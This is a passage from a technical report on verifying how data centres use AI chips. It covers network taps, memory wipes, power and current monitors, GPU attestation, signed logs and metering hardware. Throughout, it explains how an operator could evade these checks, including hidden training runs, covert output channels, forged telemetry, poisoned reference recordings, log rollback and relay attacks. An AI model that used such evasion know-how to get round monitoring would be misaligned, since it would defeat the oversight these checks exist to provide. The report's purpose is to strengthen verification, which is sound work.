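A verifier who has checked every hash from the network edge still does not know what else the chips computed. Two invented cases at the example site illustrate the problem.

In the first, the prover secretly trains a new model on 5 per cent of the site, or 5,000 GPUs, and keeps the weights in the building. If each GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic average for the Hopper generation, the run performs about 5 × 10²⁴ operations a month. Until January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The hidden run would take about 19 months to reach that threshold.

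In the second case, the prover uses a model that the site has declared and is allowed to serve, rather than training one. Its staff hide a question in ordinary prompts to that model. The model works on the question for a day and produces a one-page answer, which takes less than three seconds to send out through a covert channel of 5 kbit/s.

### What the storage network shows

The storage network connects the servers to the site's shared disks. Cankaya proposes hashing all its traffic, which would show which models and datasets the servers load and when a training run saves its state. If the servers load an undeclared model, the prover will have no declared file that matches the hashes.

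The hidden training run would normally leave traces here when it reads training data and saves its progress, which it has to do because large runs keep breaking down. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a run on 5,000 GPUs would stop about every ten hours. However, the prover could save the run's progress on drives inside the servers, where the taps cannot detect it. The verifier would have to insist on removing those drives or find a way to check what is on them.

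Cankaya prices the taps for a pod of 256 GPUs that costs about $12 million. Its storage links could carry 25.6 Tb/s, but DeepSeek's published figures suggest average use of about 6 per cent. Taps that can handle 3 Tb/s per pod should therefore be enough, provided that the pods do not all load large files at once. The parts listed come to between $35,000 and $60,000, or 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the pod's price. Some sites would also need new optical transceivers for about $40,000, which raises the total to between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent. (Cankaya's appendix gives 0.6 to 0.75 per cent before this addition, which does not match its own list of parts.)

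### Sampling the links between chips

The prover cannot capture all the traffic on the network that joins the GPUs. The links from one such pod to the others can carry about 205 Tb/s, or 25.6 terabytes a second, which comes to about 10 petabytes a second across the example site's 390 pods. Within minutes, the prover would have to store as much data as the edge taps would require it to store in a year, even under the unfavourable assumptions used for customer traffic. Storing only hashes does not solve the problem, because the prover would still have to keep the records or recompute them bit for bit.

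Cankaya instead proposes covering every link but recording each one only briefly. A passive splitter on each fibre diverts a little light to an optical switch. The switch connects one randomly chosen fibre at a time to an FPGA, so the prover cannot predict which link will be recorded. The prover labels each transfer with its job, model layer and training step, so the auditing environment can replay that step and compare its results with the recorded data.

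In training, much of this traffic consists of gradients, the corrections to the weights that GPUs calculate separately and then combine. In inference, it includes activations, the model's intermediate results. Both are such long lists of numbers that a captured piece is almost unique to the computation that produced it.

Sampling works well against the first case because the hidden run fills the links with gradient traffic for months. The run occupies about 20 of the 390 pods, so roughly 5 per cent of the samples would contain its gradients, all with false labels. By the sampling formula, 60 audits would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one falsely labelled sample. The chance is lower if the hidden run uses one of the training methods that exchange gradients rarely.

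Cankaya estimates that tapping the links between pods would cost about $25,000 per pod, or 0.2 per cent of the pod's price. Tapping the links within pods as well could bring the total to 1.5 per cent, because many of these links use cheap optics that leave too little light for a splitter. These figures exclude storage. Recording 0.01 per cent of the traffic on fully loaded links would produce 80 petabytes per pod per year. At the drive price used for customer records, storing a year of samples from the whole site would cost about €560 million, or roughly 12 per cent of the price of the pods. Keeping samples for only a week would reduce this to about €11 million, but the verifier would have to choose its challenges within that week.

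Optical switches are also scarce. Cankaya cites forecasts that the world will have 100 million H100 equivalents by 2027. Equipping them all would take about 390,000 switches. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023 and, by one forecast, will make just over 50,000 in 2029.

### Copper racks and very large pods

Splitters work only on optical fibre, and inside a rack the GPUs often communicate over copper. To copy an electrical signal at these speeds, a device has to decode it and send it on. The maker of the rack's switch chips could add an output for monitoring, or the verifier could insert retimers, small chips that clean up a signal along a cable. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds at each hop and would also need a new output. Cankaya expects either option to take at least a year and to require the manufacturers' cooperation. The verifier would also have to trust a complex chip again,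 which the taps were meant to avoid.

The amount of computing that can happen out of reach of network taps is growing. As of April 2026, according to Cankaya, each NVIDIA NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs by copper and has 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory, and a planned successor, the NVL576, would have about 150 terabytes. Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 of its own AI chips (TPUs). Many of the links in a pod are optical, but they are hard to tap because each fibre carries light in both directions and has little optical power to spare for a splitter. If taps are placed only between pods, an entire frontier training run could finish inside one Google pod without its traffic crossing a tap.

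Cankaya also says that a single NVL576 rack could train a model of today's frontier size. That seems to overstate what one rack can do, at least in a couple of months, because completing 10²⁶ operations in 60 days would require each of its 576 chips to average about 80 times the speed assumed for the example site's GPUs. But adapting a declared model to a forbidden purpose would take a prover only a small fraction of that compute, and one rack may well be enough.

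### Filling the memory

A verifier who cannot watch the traffic inside a rack can still test what is in the rack's memory. A model has to be in memory while it runs, so if random data fills the memory, there is no room for a hidden model.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested this on an H100. They placed a 60-gigabyte block of random data in the GPU's memory and, at unpredictable moments, asked for a hash that depended on both the block and a new random number. When they moved the block to the server's main memory, the answer took more than 350 milliseconds longer, a difference that was easy to see in 550 measurements. When they loaded a 72-billion-parameter language model alongside the block, the GPU's memory could not hold both, so part of the block moved out and the answers slowed down.

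The test uses little power but takes up most of the GPU's memory, so it suits machines that the prover declares idle. A prover could defeat it by running a hidden model small enough to fit in the remaining 20 gigabytes, or by having another GPU of the same type answer. Monfared and colleagues place the second method outside their threat model, but it is the obvious way to cheat in a data centre with 100,000 similar GPUs. The verifier would have to challenge all the GPUs at once or disconnect the one it is testing. The paper sets no formal threshold for when an answer counts as late and gives no error rates.

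A memory wipe goes further and overwrites everything a machine holds. At Amodo Design, samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes a procedure that needs no trust in the machine:

1. The verifier sends a random seed.
2. The machine expands the seed into a long series of 32-byte labels and writes them over its memory.
3. The verifier asks for labels from random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer.
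4. The verifier compares the answers with labels it has calculated itself from the same seed.

The machine must not be able to discard a label and recompute it when asked. Each label is therefore a hash of its own position *n* and of several earlier labels, in positions *p*₁ to *pₖ*:

*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n* ‖ *L*(*p*₁) ‖ … ‖ *L*(*pₖ*)).

The symbol ‖ means the values are joined end to end. In the tests on main memory, recomputing a missing label took at least 65,536 hashes, while the processor could calculate only about 40,900 in a millisecond. This margin is small, since a processor twice as fast could recompute a label in time. The verifier could widen it by allowing less time, because an honest answer should take far less than a millisecond.

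The first version of the calculation was too slow because it produced about 2,000 times as many labels as the memory could hold and kept only those that were hardest to recompute. Filling 130 GiB would have taken about 61 hours. Splitting the memory into many small sections made it much faster. samdorey estimates from tests on H200 hardware that filling one compute tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system, not counting its disks, would take 43 minutes.

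Disks are much slower to wipe. A 1-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 over a full wipe and took 95 minutes. At that rate, the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours. A weekly wipe would therefore take up 0.4 per cent of the site's working time without the disks and 14 per cent with them. This is a strong reason to use servers without their own drives.

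All connected machines have to be wiped together, or the prover could keep hidden data ahead of the wipe by moving it between machines. The wipe also has to spare the memory that holds the wiping software, which Amodo Design expects to be less than 1 GiB per system. If 0.1 GiB of that were free in each of the example site's 12,500 eight-GPU servers, the prover could spread a 1-terabyte model across them. Network switches have memory too, and nobody has yet worked out how to wipe it.

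Regular wipes would still seriously hinder the hidden training run. After each wipe the prover would have to restore the run's saved state, which is several times larger than the finished model, and the obvious place to keep it is the shared storage that the taps monitor. Wipes are much less useful against the secret question, because the prover may reload the declared model afterwards and ask again.

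### Five per cent of the month

Compute accounting depends on knowing how fast the chips work. If the prover declares that the example site produced 492 trillion tokens in June, this takes 68.4 million GPU-hours at 2,000 tokens a second per GPU. The site had 72 million GPU-hours, so 3.6 million, or 5 per cent, are unexplained, which is exactly the capacity of the hidden training run.

The difference could also come from an error in the assumed speed. At 1,900 tokens a second, the same tokens would have taken all 72 million hours. Speed depends on the length of the conversations, the batch sizes and the quality of the software, so an honest site's speed could easily differ from an estimate by 5 per cent. A dishonest prover could claim to be running slower software than it really is and use the spare time for hidden work. The verifier therefore has to measure the declared software's speed itself,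 using batch sizes that replay has confirmed. For declared training, it would measure the time per training step in the same way. Baker and colleagues list this kind of modelling among the unsolved research problems.

Even a month with no unexplained hours does not rule out hidden work, because a busy GPU may be using only a small part of its arithmetic capacity. The figure of 2,000 tokens a second comes from DeepSeek's servers, whose model uses about 37 billion parameters per token. Generating those tokens takes

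2 × 37 billion × 2,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second,

about 15 per cent of what a Hopper GPU can do in 16-bit arithmetic. The limit on generating text is usually how fast the GPU can read its memory. A second program could use some of the remaining arithmetic capacity, although it would probably slow the first one down.

### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation takes energy, and a meter on the supply cable needs no cooperation from the chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work such a meter can exclude. They model the energy a chip uses as

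*E* = *r* × *C* + *E*₀,

where *C* is the number of operations, *r* is the energy per operation and *E*₀ is the overhead. The meter shows only *E*. On an NVIDIA A100, *r* ranged from 0.79 picojoules for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit arithmetic on less convenient numbers. A prover can run the declared work as cheaply as possible, let the verifier assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work.

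Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, and *β* the largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot exclude, as a share of the same capacity. Then

*β* = the smaller of *h* × (*r*ₕᵢ − *r*ₗₒ) / *r*꜀ₒᵥ + *b* and (1 − *h*) × *γ*.

The first expression is the energy the prover can hide, converted into operations. *r*ₕᵢ and *r*ₗₒ are the highest and lowest plausible values for the energy used by a declared operation, *r*꜀ₒᵥ is the energy used by a hidden one, and *b* allows for uncertainty about the overhead. The second expression is the capacity left over, where *γ* is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared work's format.

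For declared 16-bit work and hidden 8-bit work, the measured costs were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules, *b* was about 0.26 and *γ* was 2. The worst case for the verifier is *h* = 0.42:

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16, and (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16.

The meter alone therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the chip could have done in the declared format. This bound assumes that every uncertainty favours the prover at once. A schedule that the researchers actually constructed could hide at least 41 per cent.

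The bound falls to 5.9 per cent in the most restricted case, where the verifier can also re-run the declared work under the conditions it observed. For the example site, 5.9 per cent equals the full capacity of 5,900 GPUs, so even this bound would not rule out the hidden training run. The measurements come from a single A100 and its built-in energy counter, and other chips will give different figures.

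### Recognising training by its current

Training and inference also draw power in different patterns over time. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, trained a classifier on five-second recordings of the current a GPU draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that the classifier distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy on families of models it had not seen. The detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 per cent for one kind of disguised training, though a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent.

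Kimpson instead has the verifier record the current only during work that the prover has declared. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different from those recordings. This needs no examples of cheating, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how the prover will disguise it. Kimpson clamped a probe to the supply cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

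These results depend on a reference recording that contains all the declared work and nothing else. If the verifier forgets to record one kind of declared work, the mistake is obvious because the monitor raises alarms whenever that work runs. It is more dangerous if the prover trains during the recording. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed one form of hidden training completely and raised no extra alarms on declared work. It still detected ordinary training, so testing it with ordinary training would not have revealed the problem. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and test the monitor with training that closely resembles declared work.

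One false alarm every 8.8 hours per probe would also add up to more than 11,000 an hour if the example site had a probe on each of 100,000 GPUs. Kimpson used a single small model with 168 million parameters, and a real site would have many more kinds of declared work to record. For now, inspectors could use the method to decide where to look, but it could not support an accusation by itself.

GPUs already report their own power, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine such readings, taken once a second, to tell training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy across nine types of GPU. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 per cent against unfamiliar disguises designed by someone who had studied the classifier. A more fundamental problem is that a prover who controls the machine can forge the readings,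 whereas a probe on the cable belongs to the verifier. Rahman and Tajdari say the method needs tamper-resistant hardware to protect the readings.

### The short answer

Most of these checks would miss the secret question. The declared model is already in memory, so the storage taps record nothing unusual. The current has its usual pattern because the work is ordinary inference. If one eight-GPU server handles the question, its chips might exchange results entirely over copper. Using that server for a month takes 5,760 GPU-hours, or 0.008 per cent of the site's total, which is far too little to show up in any accounting.

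A hidden training run leads to the same problem if it succeeds, because a model that never leaves the building is useful only if someone can question it and get the answers out. The prover could not pass off the hidden model's answers as those of a declared model, since they would fail replay, so the prover would have to use the same slow channels.

The prover can run a secret request on an idle machine or a busy one. The verifier can guard against the use of idle machines by cutting their power or filling their memory with random data. On a busy machine, the secret request may join customers' batches, and exact replay can then reveal that the reported batch size is false.

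An audit can detect cheating only if it samples the server that is cheating. If one server in 12,500 cheats throughout the month, the verifier needs about 37,500 audits for a 95 per cent chance of opening one of its records, and more if some batches show no difference when replayed. About 35 large server processors could replay that many conversations in a day. If the server cheats for only one day, the verifier needs more than a million audits, and if it cheats for one hour, 27 million. To find such brief use without relying on chance, the verifier would need a complete log of what each chip ran, which only the chip itself could sign.

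## What confidential computing and attestation can prove

Cloud companies already rent out machines that sign statements about themselves. A hospital that wants to run a model on patient records without letting the hardware's owner read them can check the machine's signed statement before sending any data. The hospital distrusts the operator but chooses the software itself. In compute verification, the prover both operates the machine and chooses the software, so the verifier also has to find out what that software does.

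NVIDIA's confidential mode works only when the GPU is attached to a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and in a confidential one the CPU encrypts the memory with a key that the operator can't obtain. Intel and AMD both make processors that do this.

### One attestation, step by step

NVIDIA has published only an outline of its design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest for the H100 by intercepting messages between the GPU and its driver, the software that controls it. An attestation relies on digital signatures. Anyone with the public half of a key can check a signature, but only a holder of the secret half can make one. The procedure runs as follows:

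1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the GPU and signs a certificate, which states that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA device.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of its built-in software, or firmware, before running it. It also hashes the firmware and its settings. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The GPU mixes its burned-in secret with some of the measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key, so altered firmware would lead to a different key. The burned-in key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
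4. The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine agree on temporary keys, which encrypt the data that passes between them.
5. The verifier sends a random number. The GPU puts this number and its measurements into a report and signs it with the attestation key. The prover can't reuse an old report, because it would contain the wrong number.
6. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate, of which it keeps its own copy. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
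7. The report identifies the versions of the driver and firmware. The verifier fetches NVIDIA's signed list of correct hashes for those versions and compares it with the 64 measurements in the report.
8. The CPU signs a similar report on the virtual machine, including a hash of the software it started with. If both reports pass, the GPU can begin work.

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, timed the combined check of CPU and GPU at about 1.2 seconds on an H200 server, without network delays. Their checking software did not recognise every measurement in the H200's report, and they let it skip the ones it did not recognise. The result of an attestation therefore depends on which checks the verifier's software makes.

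On an isolated site, the verifier should check attestation reports inside the auditing environment. Many signature schemes use a random number, and a compromised machine could hide a message in its choice of that number, and the message would get out if the signature left the site. To check the reports inside, the verifier would have to bring in copies of NVIDIA's reference hashes and revocation list, which would be only as current as the last delivery.

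### What the two reports contain

| Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Is the GPU a genuine NVIDIA product? | GPU report |
| Which firmware and driver does it use, and is confidential mode on? | GPU report |
| What software did the virtual machine start with? | CPU report |
| Which models, prompts and outputs did it handle? | Only a log kept by that software |
| How much did the GPU compute? | Only a log or a counter |
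| What did the GPU do before this start, or after the machine stopped? | Neither report |
| How many other GPUs does the operator have? | Neither report |

A GPU that serves customers and a GPU that trains a forbidden model produce the same measurements if they have the same firmware, driver and settings. The CPU's report can distinguish them only if the software measured at startup determines everything that runs later.

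Ordinary cloud software does not meet that condition. Schambach and colleagues note that an administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing servers, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine that has already passed attestation. They were worried about an administrator stealing a customer's data, but in compute verification the administrator works for the prover and could use the same command line to start an undeclared program. The verifier should therefore approve only software that prevents such access and runs only programs on a fixed list. Schambach and colleagues added a component that measures each application before giving it any keys, which took about 15 milliseconds.

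### A log that the software signs

Approved software could also keep a signed record of what it does. When it starts, it would create a signing key inside the virtual machine and put a hash of the matching public key in the CPU's report, which has a field for such data. Anyone who has checked the report then knows that signatures made with this key come from the approved software.

For each answer, the software would write an entry *e*ᵢ and calculate a link

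*c*ᵢ = *H*(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where *H* is a hash function and *c*ᵢ₋₁ is the link from the entry before. Suppose a server at the example site gives a customer a 120-token answer while it handles 63 other requests. The entry, with invented and shortened hashes, might look like this:

| Field | Entry 81,205 |
|---|---|
| Link from entry 81,204 | 9f3c… |
| Hash of the model | 41d0… |
| Hash of the prompt, seed and settings | c27a… |
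| Hash of the output | 08be… |
| Steps during which the answer was generated | 5,500,001 to 5,500,120 |
| Batch size | 64 at every step |
| New link, the hash of all the fields above | e51b… |

To audit this entry, the verifier asks the prover to supply the prompt and output to the auditing environment, which hashes them and compares the results with c27a… and 08be…. The verifier can then replay the answer with a batch size of 64 and check that the same text crossed the tap at the network edge. If the prover had deleted entry 81,204, the first field of this entry would no longer match anything. To hide the deletion, the prover would have to recalculate every later link and obtain new signatures from a key it cannot access.

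The prover could still cut off the end of the log and claim that the server had been switched off. The servers should therefore combine their latest links into a single hash for the whole site and send it to the verifier every few minutes. The log entries should stay on the site, because someone with the hash of a short prompt could work out the prompt by guessing.

Such a log would help most in detecting a secret request hidden in a batch of ordinary ones. Replay alone might need tens of thousands of audits to find it. With the log, an auditor can check every step without re-running anything. For example, if the batch size at step 5,500,050 was 64, exactly 64 log entries must cover that step. To leave one out, the prover would have to change the software, which would alter the hash in the CPU's report.

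The log would not show what a request was for. If the prover's staff put a forbidden question to the declared model, the log would record it truthfully, like any other request. A long output that never crossed the network edge might attract attention. But many services hide a model's intermediate reasoning from their customers, so entries for permitted requests would often look the same. The verifier could sample such entries more heavily, but it would still need rules for judging what it found.

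All of this assumes that the approved software cannot run a model without logging it, so both parties would have to examine a large and frequently updated program. It also assumes that the chip's keys are secure and its maker is honest, which a rival state may not accept.

### Attesting where a model came from

In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that produces much of this evidence. They call the method property attestation, because the signed report describes a property of a model or dataset as well as the machine. Their software runs in a confidential virtual machine with one H100. It hashes the inputs and outputs of an operation and places the hashes in the CPU's report, along with the GPU's attestation and a random challenge.

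For a single answer, the hashes cover the question, the model, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the response. For fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data), they cover the original model, the data, the settings and the resulting model. A verifier can link reports that share a hash. It could then confirm, without seeing the model or the data, that an answer came from a model fine-tuned on an approved dataset, for instance.

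Large datasets need special treatment. They don't fit in protected memory, so they stay on disks that the operator controls, and the operator could alter a record between the moment the software hashes it and the moment training uses it. The software therefore hashes each record as training reads it. But training reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would depend on that order. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers:

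MSH = ∏ *h*(*b*)^*m*.

Here *b* is a record, *h*(*b*) is the number it hashes to and *m* is how many times it was read during training. If three records gave 3, 5 and 7, the product would be 105 in any order. The real calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a 2,048-bit prime, so the result has a fixed size. The software attaches each record's position in the dataset to the record before hashing the two together, so the operator can't swap two records unnoticed.

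The extra time depends on how much other work there is:

| Operation | Without hashing | With hashing |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Training a model with 124 million parameters | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Calculating statistics of a large dataset | 332 minutes | 577 minutes |
| Single-question test, 8 billion parameters | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |
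| Conversations totalling 50 questions, same model | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |

In the first three cases, the software read the dataset from disk and spent about 2.5 milliseconds hashing each record, which matters only if the main task is quick. In the last two cases, it spent most of the extra time hashing the 15-gigabyte model. A server that keeps the same model loaded could hash it once and refer to the result in every entry.

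An analysis with a security-protocol tool confirmed that an attacker who controls the host machine could not forge these reports, provided that the virtual machine and its GPU together form one trusted unit. Nobody has yet extended the method to a large training run. An AI agreement would need it most for frontier runs, which use thousands of GPUs. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each server could prove its own share and a verifier could combine the multiset hashes, but they leave open how to deal with corrupted servers.

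### Work outside the log

Each report and log entry shows that some work took place, but none shows that the GPU did nothing else. Suppose a server runs approved software from 1 June. On 12 June, the operator restarts it in ordinary mode, trains a secret model for six hours, and then restarts the approved software. The new attestation passes and every entry in both logs is true, but none of this evidence records the six hours of training. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a "one-time startup event", which is enough for a cloud customer, who only needs protection while using the machine.

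Absences of this kind could add up to as much GPU time as the hidden training run on 5 per cent of the example site. If all 100,000 GPUs left confidential mode for 72 minutes a day, their total time outside it would equal that of 5,000 GPUs running all day.

To rule this out, the verifier first needs continuous coverage. NVIDIA's design helps because only the virtual machine that a GPU belongs to can give it work. Gu and colleagues tested part of this barrier by reading all 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers from outside. In confidential mode, 99.78 per cent of them returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and the researchers could not tell whether any of these posed a risk because NVIDIA does not document them. As long as the barrier holds, a gap in the log means that the GPU was idle.

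The verifier also has to know that the machine never left this state. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU's temporary keys disappear when the operator resets the GPU or shuts down the virtual machine. If the log's signing key also exists only in protected memory, a restarted machine has to create a new one. Two links that arrive ten minutes apart, signed with the same key, therefore show that the machine was not restarted in between. The operator can also detach a GPU from a running virtual machine, so the approved software would have to challenge its own GPUs at short intervals and log the results.

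Machines also restart for legitimate reasons, but not often enough to hide much. At the failure rate that Meta reported for its Llama 3 training, the example site would have about 48 failures a day. Even if each failure put an eight-GPU server out of action for a whole day, the gaps would be only 0.4 per cent of the site's GPU time. Planned maintenance would add to this, but unexplained gaps of 5 per cent would stand out.

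The prover could also roll the log back. After a restart, the software has to read the earlier log from a disk, and the prover could supply an old copy that is missing the last few hours. The links already sent to the verifier limit the undetected loss to the minutes since the last link was sent. A counter in the chip that can only go up would prevent that loss too.

A counter of all the operations a GPU has ever performed would be even more useful, because it would also record work done outside confidential mode. A GPU running throughout June at 400 trillion operations a second would add about 1.04 × 10²¹ to the counter. If the log accounted for 0.99 × 10²¹, the other 5 × 10¹⁹ would be about 35 hours of undeclared work.

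Existing GPUs do not provide such a counter. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the H100 can count its operations, but its counters are meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware. NVIDIA also disables its performance counters in full confidential mode, because detailed readings could reveal what the chip is processing. A single daily total would reveal far less, but NVIDIA would have to add that feature.

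Finally, the verifier needs a list of all the chips, because the logs would not show that a GPU is missing if it has never produced a report. Each GPU has its own certificate, so inspectors could match each of the 100,000 devices in the building to an identity and require it to respond regularly or stay switched off. The link between an identity and a physical machine is weak, because an undeclared server could forward the verifier's challenge to a genuine GPU elsewhere and pass on the answer as its own. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, list preventing such relay and substitution attacks among the problems the industry still has to solve. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne suggests combining attestation of all components with tamper-evident cameras and logs of who enters. Aarne says this still requires research,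 and standards precise enough for an agreement to cite.

### Chips designed to account for their work

Several research groups propose building this accounting into the chip or its package. The most ambitious proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), by Petrie and colleagues. As Ansari describes it, a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all instructions and data passing in and out. It counts operations without counting the same work twice. If somebody opens the enclosure, the processor erases its secrets and can permanently disable itself by blowing tiny fuses.

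Because all work has to pass through the second processor, its records could support claims that something did not happen. For example, if the processor counted 10²¹ operations in a month and the declared jobs accounted for all of them, the chip could not have done a secret training run that month. Nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if another processor handled all its traffic. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules.

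A separate design by Petrie would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds a computation allowance that falls with use, and the chip stops working properly unless the blocks receive a signed licence to continue. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. The blocks would limit how much the chip computes without showing what it computes. Adapting the counters that GPUs already have is the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined adversary.

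Ansari rates on-chip metering, FlexHEG and the use of TEEs to verify AI workloads as "requires R&D", meaning each idea is plausible but has no working prototype. For on-chip metering, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development at a leading chip firm, followed by four more years until enough of the chips are in use. If development began at the end of 2026, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and late 2034. The rating seems too pessimistic for TEEs, since Chantasantitam and colleagues have a working prototype for one GPU. But that prototype does not count all the chip's work and was not designed to withstand a state with physical access to the hardware.

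### What confidential mode costs

The log is complete only if the operator keeps confidential mode on all the time, so a large loss of speed would be a serious obstacle. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the loss by running the same work with the mode on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company with an interest in low figures, though they also published the poor results.

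| Workload | GPUs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation, improved software | 1 | under 1% |
| Text generation, 2,048-token answers | 4 | about 1.5% |
| Text generation, 2,048-token answers | 8 | about 3% |
| Text generation, 256-token answers | 8 | about 14% |
| Text generation, standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Training in 16-bit arithmetic | 8 | 10–13% |

The headline result is that well-configured text generation loses about 1 to 3 per cent, while a bad configuration can lose 30 to 40 per cent. The GPU's own arithmetic is hardly affected. Much of the loss comes from the encrypted path between the CPU and the GPU, where each command takes about 12 microseconds longer than usual. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation:

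185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds.

This lengthened each step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Bundling the commands into one package avoids most of the delay. In the 34 to 39 per cent case, the GPU also sat idle while the software copied each finished token back to the CPU. Asad and Grunseid removed that delay by moving the copying to a separate process.

Training loses more performance because its GPUs exchange a lot of data. Encryption reduced the capacity of the links between them by 10 to 18 per cent, depending on the type of transfer, and software changes cannot recover the lost capacity. Training in 8-bit arithmetic slowed the most, with steps taking 24 per cent longer.

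Other measurements fit this pattern. NVIDIA reports losses of 1 to 7.5 per cent for a large model on its newer B300 GPUs. Schambach and colleagues measured losses of 35 to 63 per cent on an H200, but they used a small model, short prompts and older software, so the fixed delays had a larger effect.

Even a 3 per cent loss at the example site equals the work of 3,000 GPUs. At the price per GPU of xAI's Colossus 1, that is about $140 million of equipment, whereas Cankaya estimated that the parts for edge taps at a site twice as large would cost less than $1 million. Operators who sell privacy to their customers may accept the loss anyway, but for others it would be the largest cost of any verification method described so far.

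The prover could also exaggerate the performance loss in compute accounting, blaming confidential mode for a 35 per cent slowdown when the real loss was only 3 per cent. The CPU's report helps if it identifies the exact software whose speed the verifier has to measure.

### From one GPU to a rack

Confidential computing now supports work spread over several GPUs, as the measurements on eight B200s show. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that it did not yet do so, and therefore suited only small checks. That was true of the first version for the H100, which attached one GPU to each confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA then added a mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, in which attestation covers the GPUs and the four switches that connect them, but data passes between the GPUs unencrypted. The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, also encrypts the links between GPUs. In the forum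 thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user confirms that this feature works on eight-GPU B200 systems.

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every link among them. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), sales through partners will start in the second half of 2026. Attestation at this scale has to cover dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system, which Nertney and Gilson describe as a challenge in itself.

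The hidden run on 5,000 GPUs would fill about 70 of these racks, and a declared frontier run would fill many more. On Blackwell servers, confidential mode stops network cards from reading and writing GPU memory directly, as they usually do. Data for another server therefore has to pass through the CPU's memory over the encrypted path, which carried about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU in Asad and Grunseid's tests. The links between the example site's pods can carry about ten times as much.

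A new standard, TDISP, would restore the shortcut by bringing the network card and the GPU inside the protected boundary, but both devices and the CPU have to support it. TDISP was not yet available on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, and they did not measure training across several servers. NVIDIA has its own method for confidential computing across several servers, which Nertney and Gilson presented in June 2026. For now, the published measurements support attested logs for models that fit on one server, but provide little evidence about the overhead of attesting a frontier training run.

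Support for confidential computing also depends on the make and age of the chip. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, so sites with older GPUs would have to replace them or rely on other evidence. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's product as the first commercial confidential computing product for GPUs. Researchers have studied similar protection for other AI chips, such as the processors from the British company Graphcore mentioned by Schambach and colleagues. An agreement between rival states would also have to cover Google's TPUs and Chinese accelerators. Each maker would need to install secret keys in its chips, issue certificates and publish reference hashes before its chips could produce comparable evidence.

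## Attestation when the operator controls the hardware

A customer who rents a confidential virtual machine distrusts the cloud company's administrators but relies on the company to keep intruders away from the server. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, the customer treats the company as a possible attacker when it runs the host software but trusts it, as the party that houses the machine, "to refrain from invasive physical attacks". This trust is reasonable for a hospital renting from a large cloud company, which has a reputation to protect and little use for the hospital's records.

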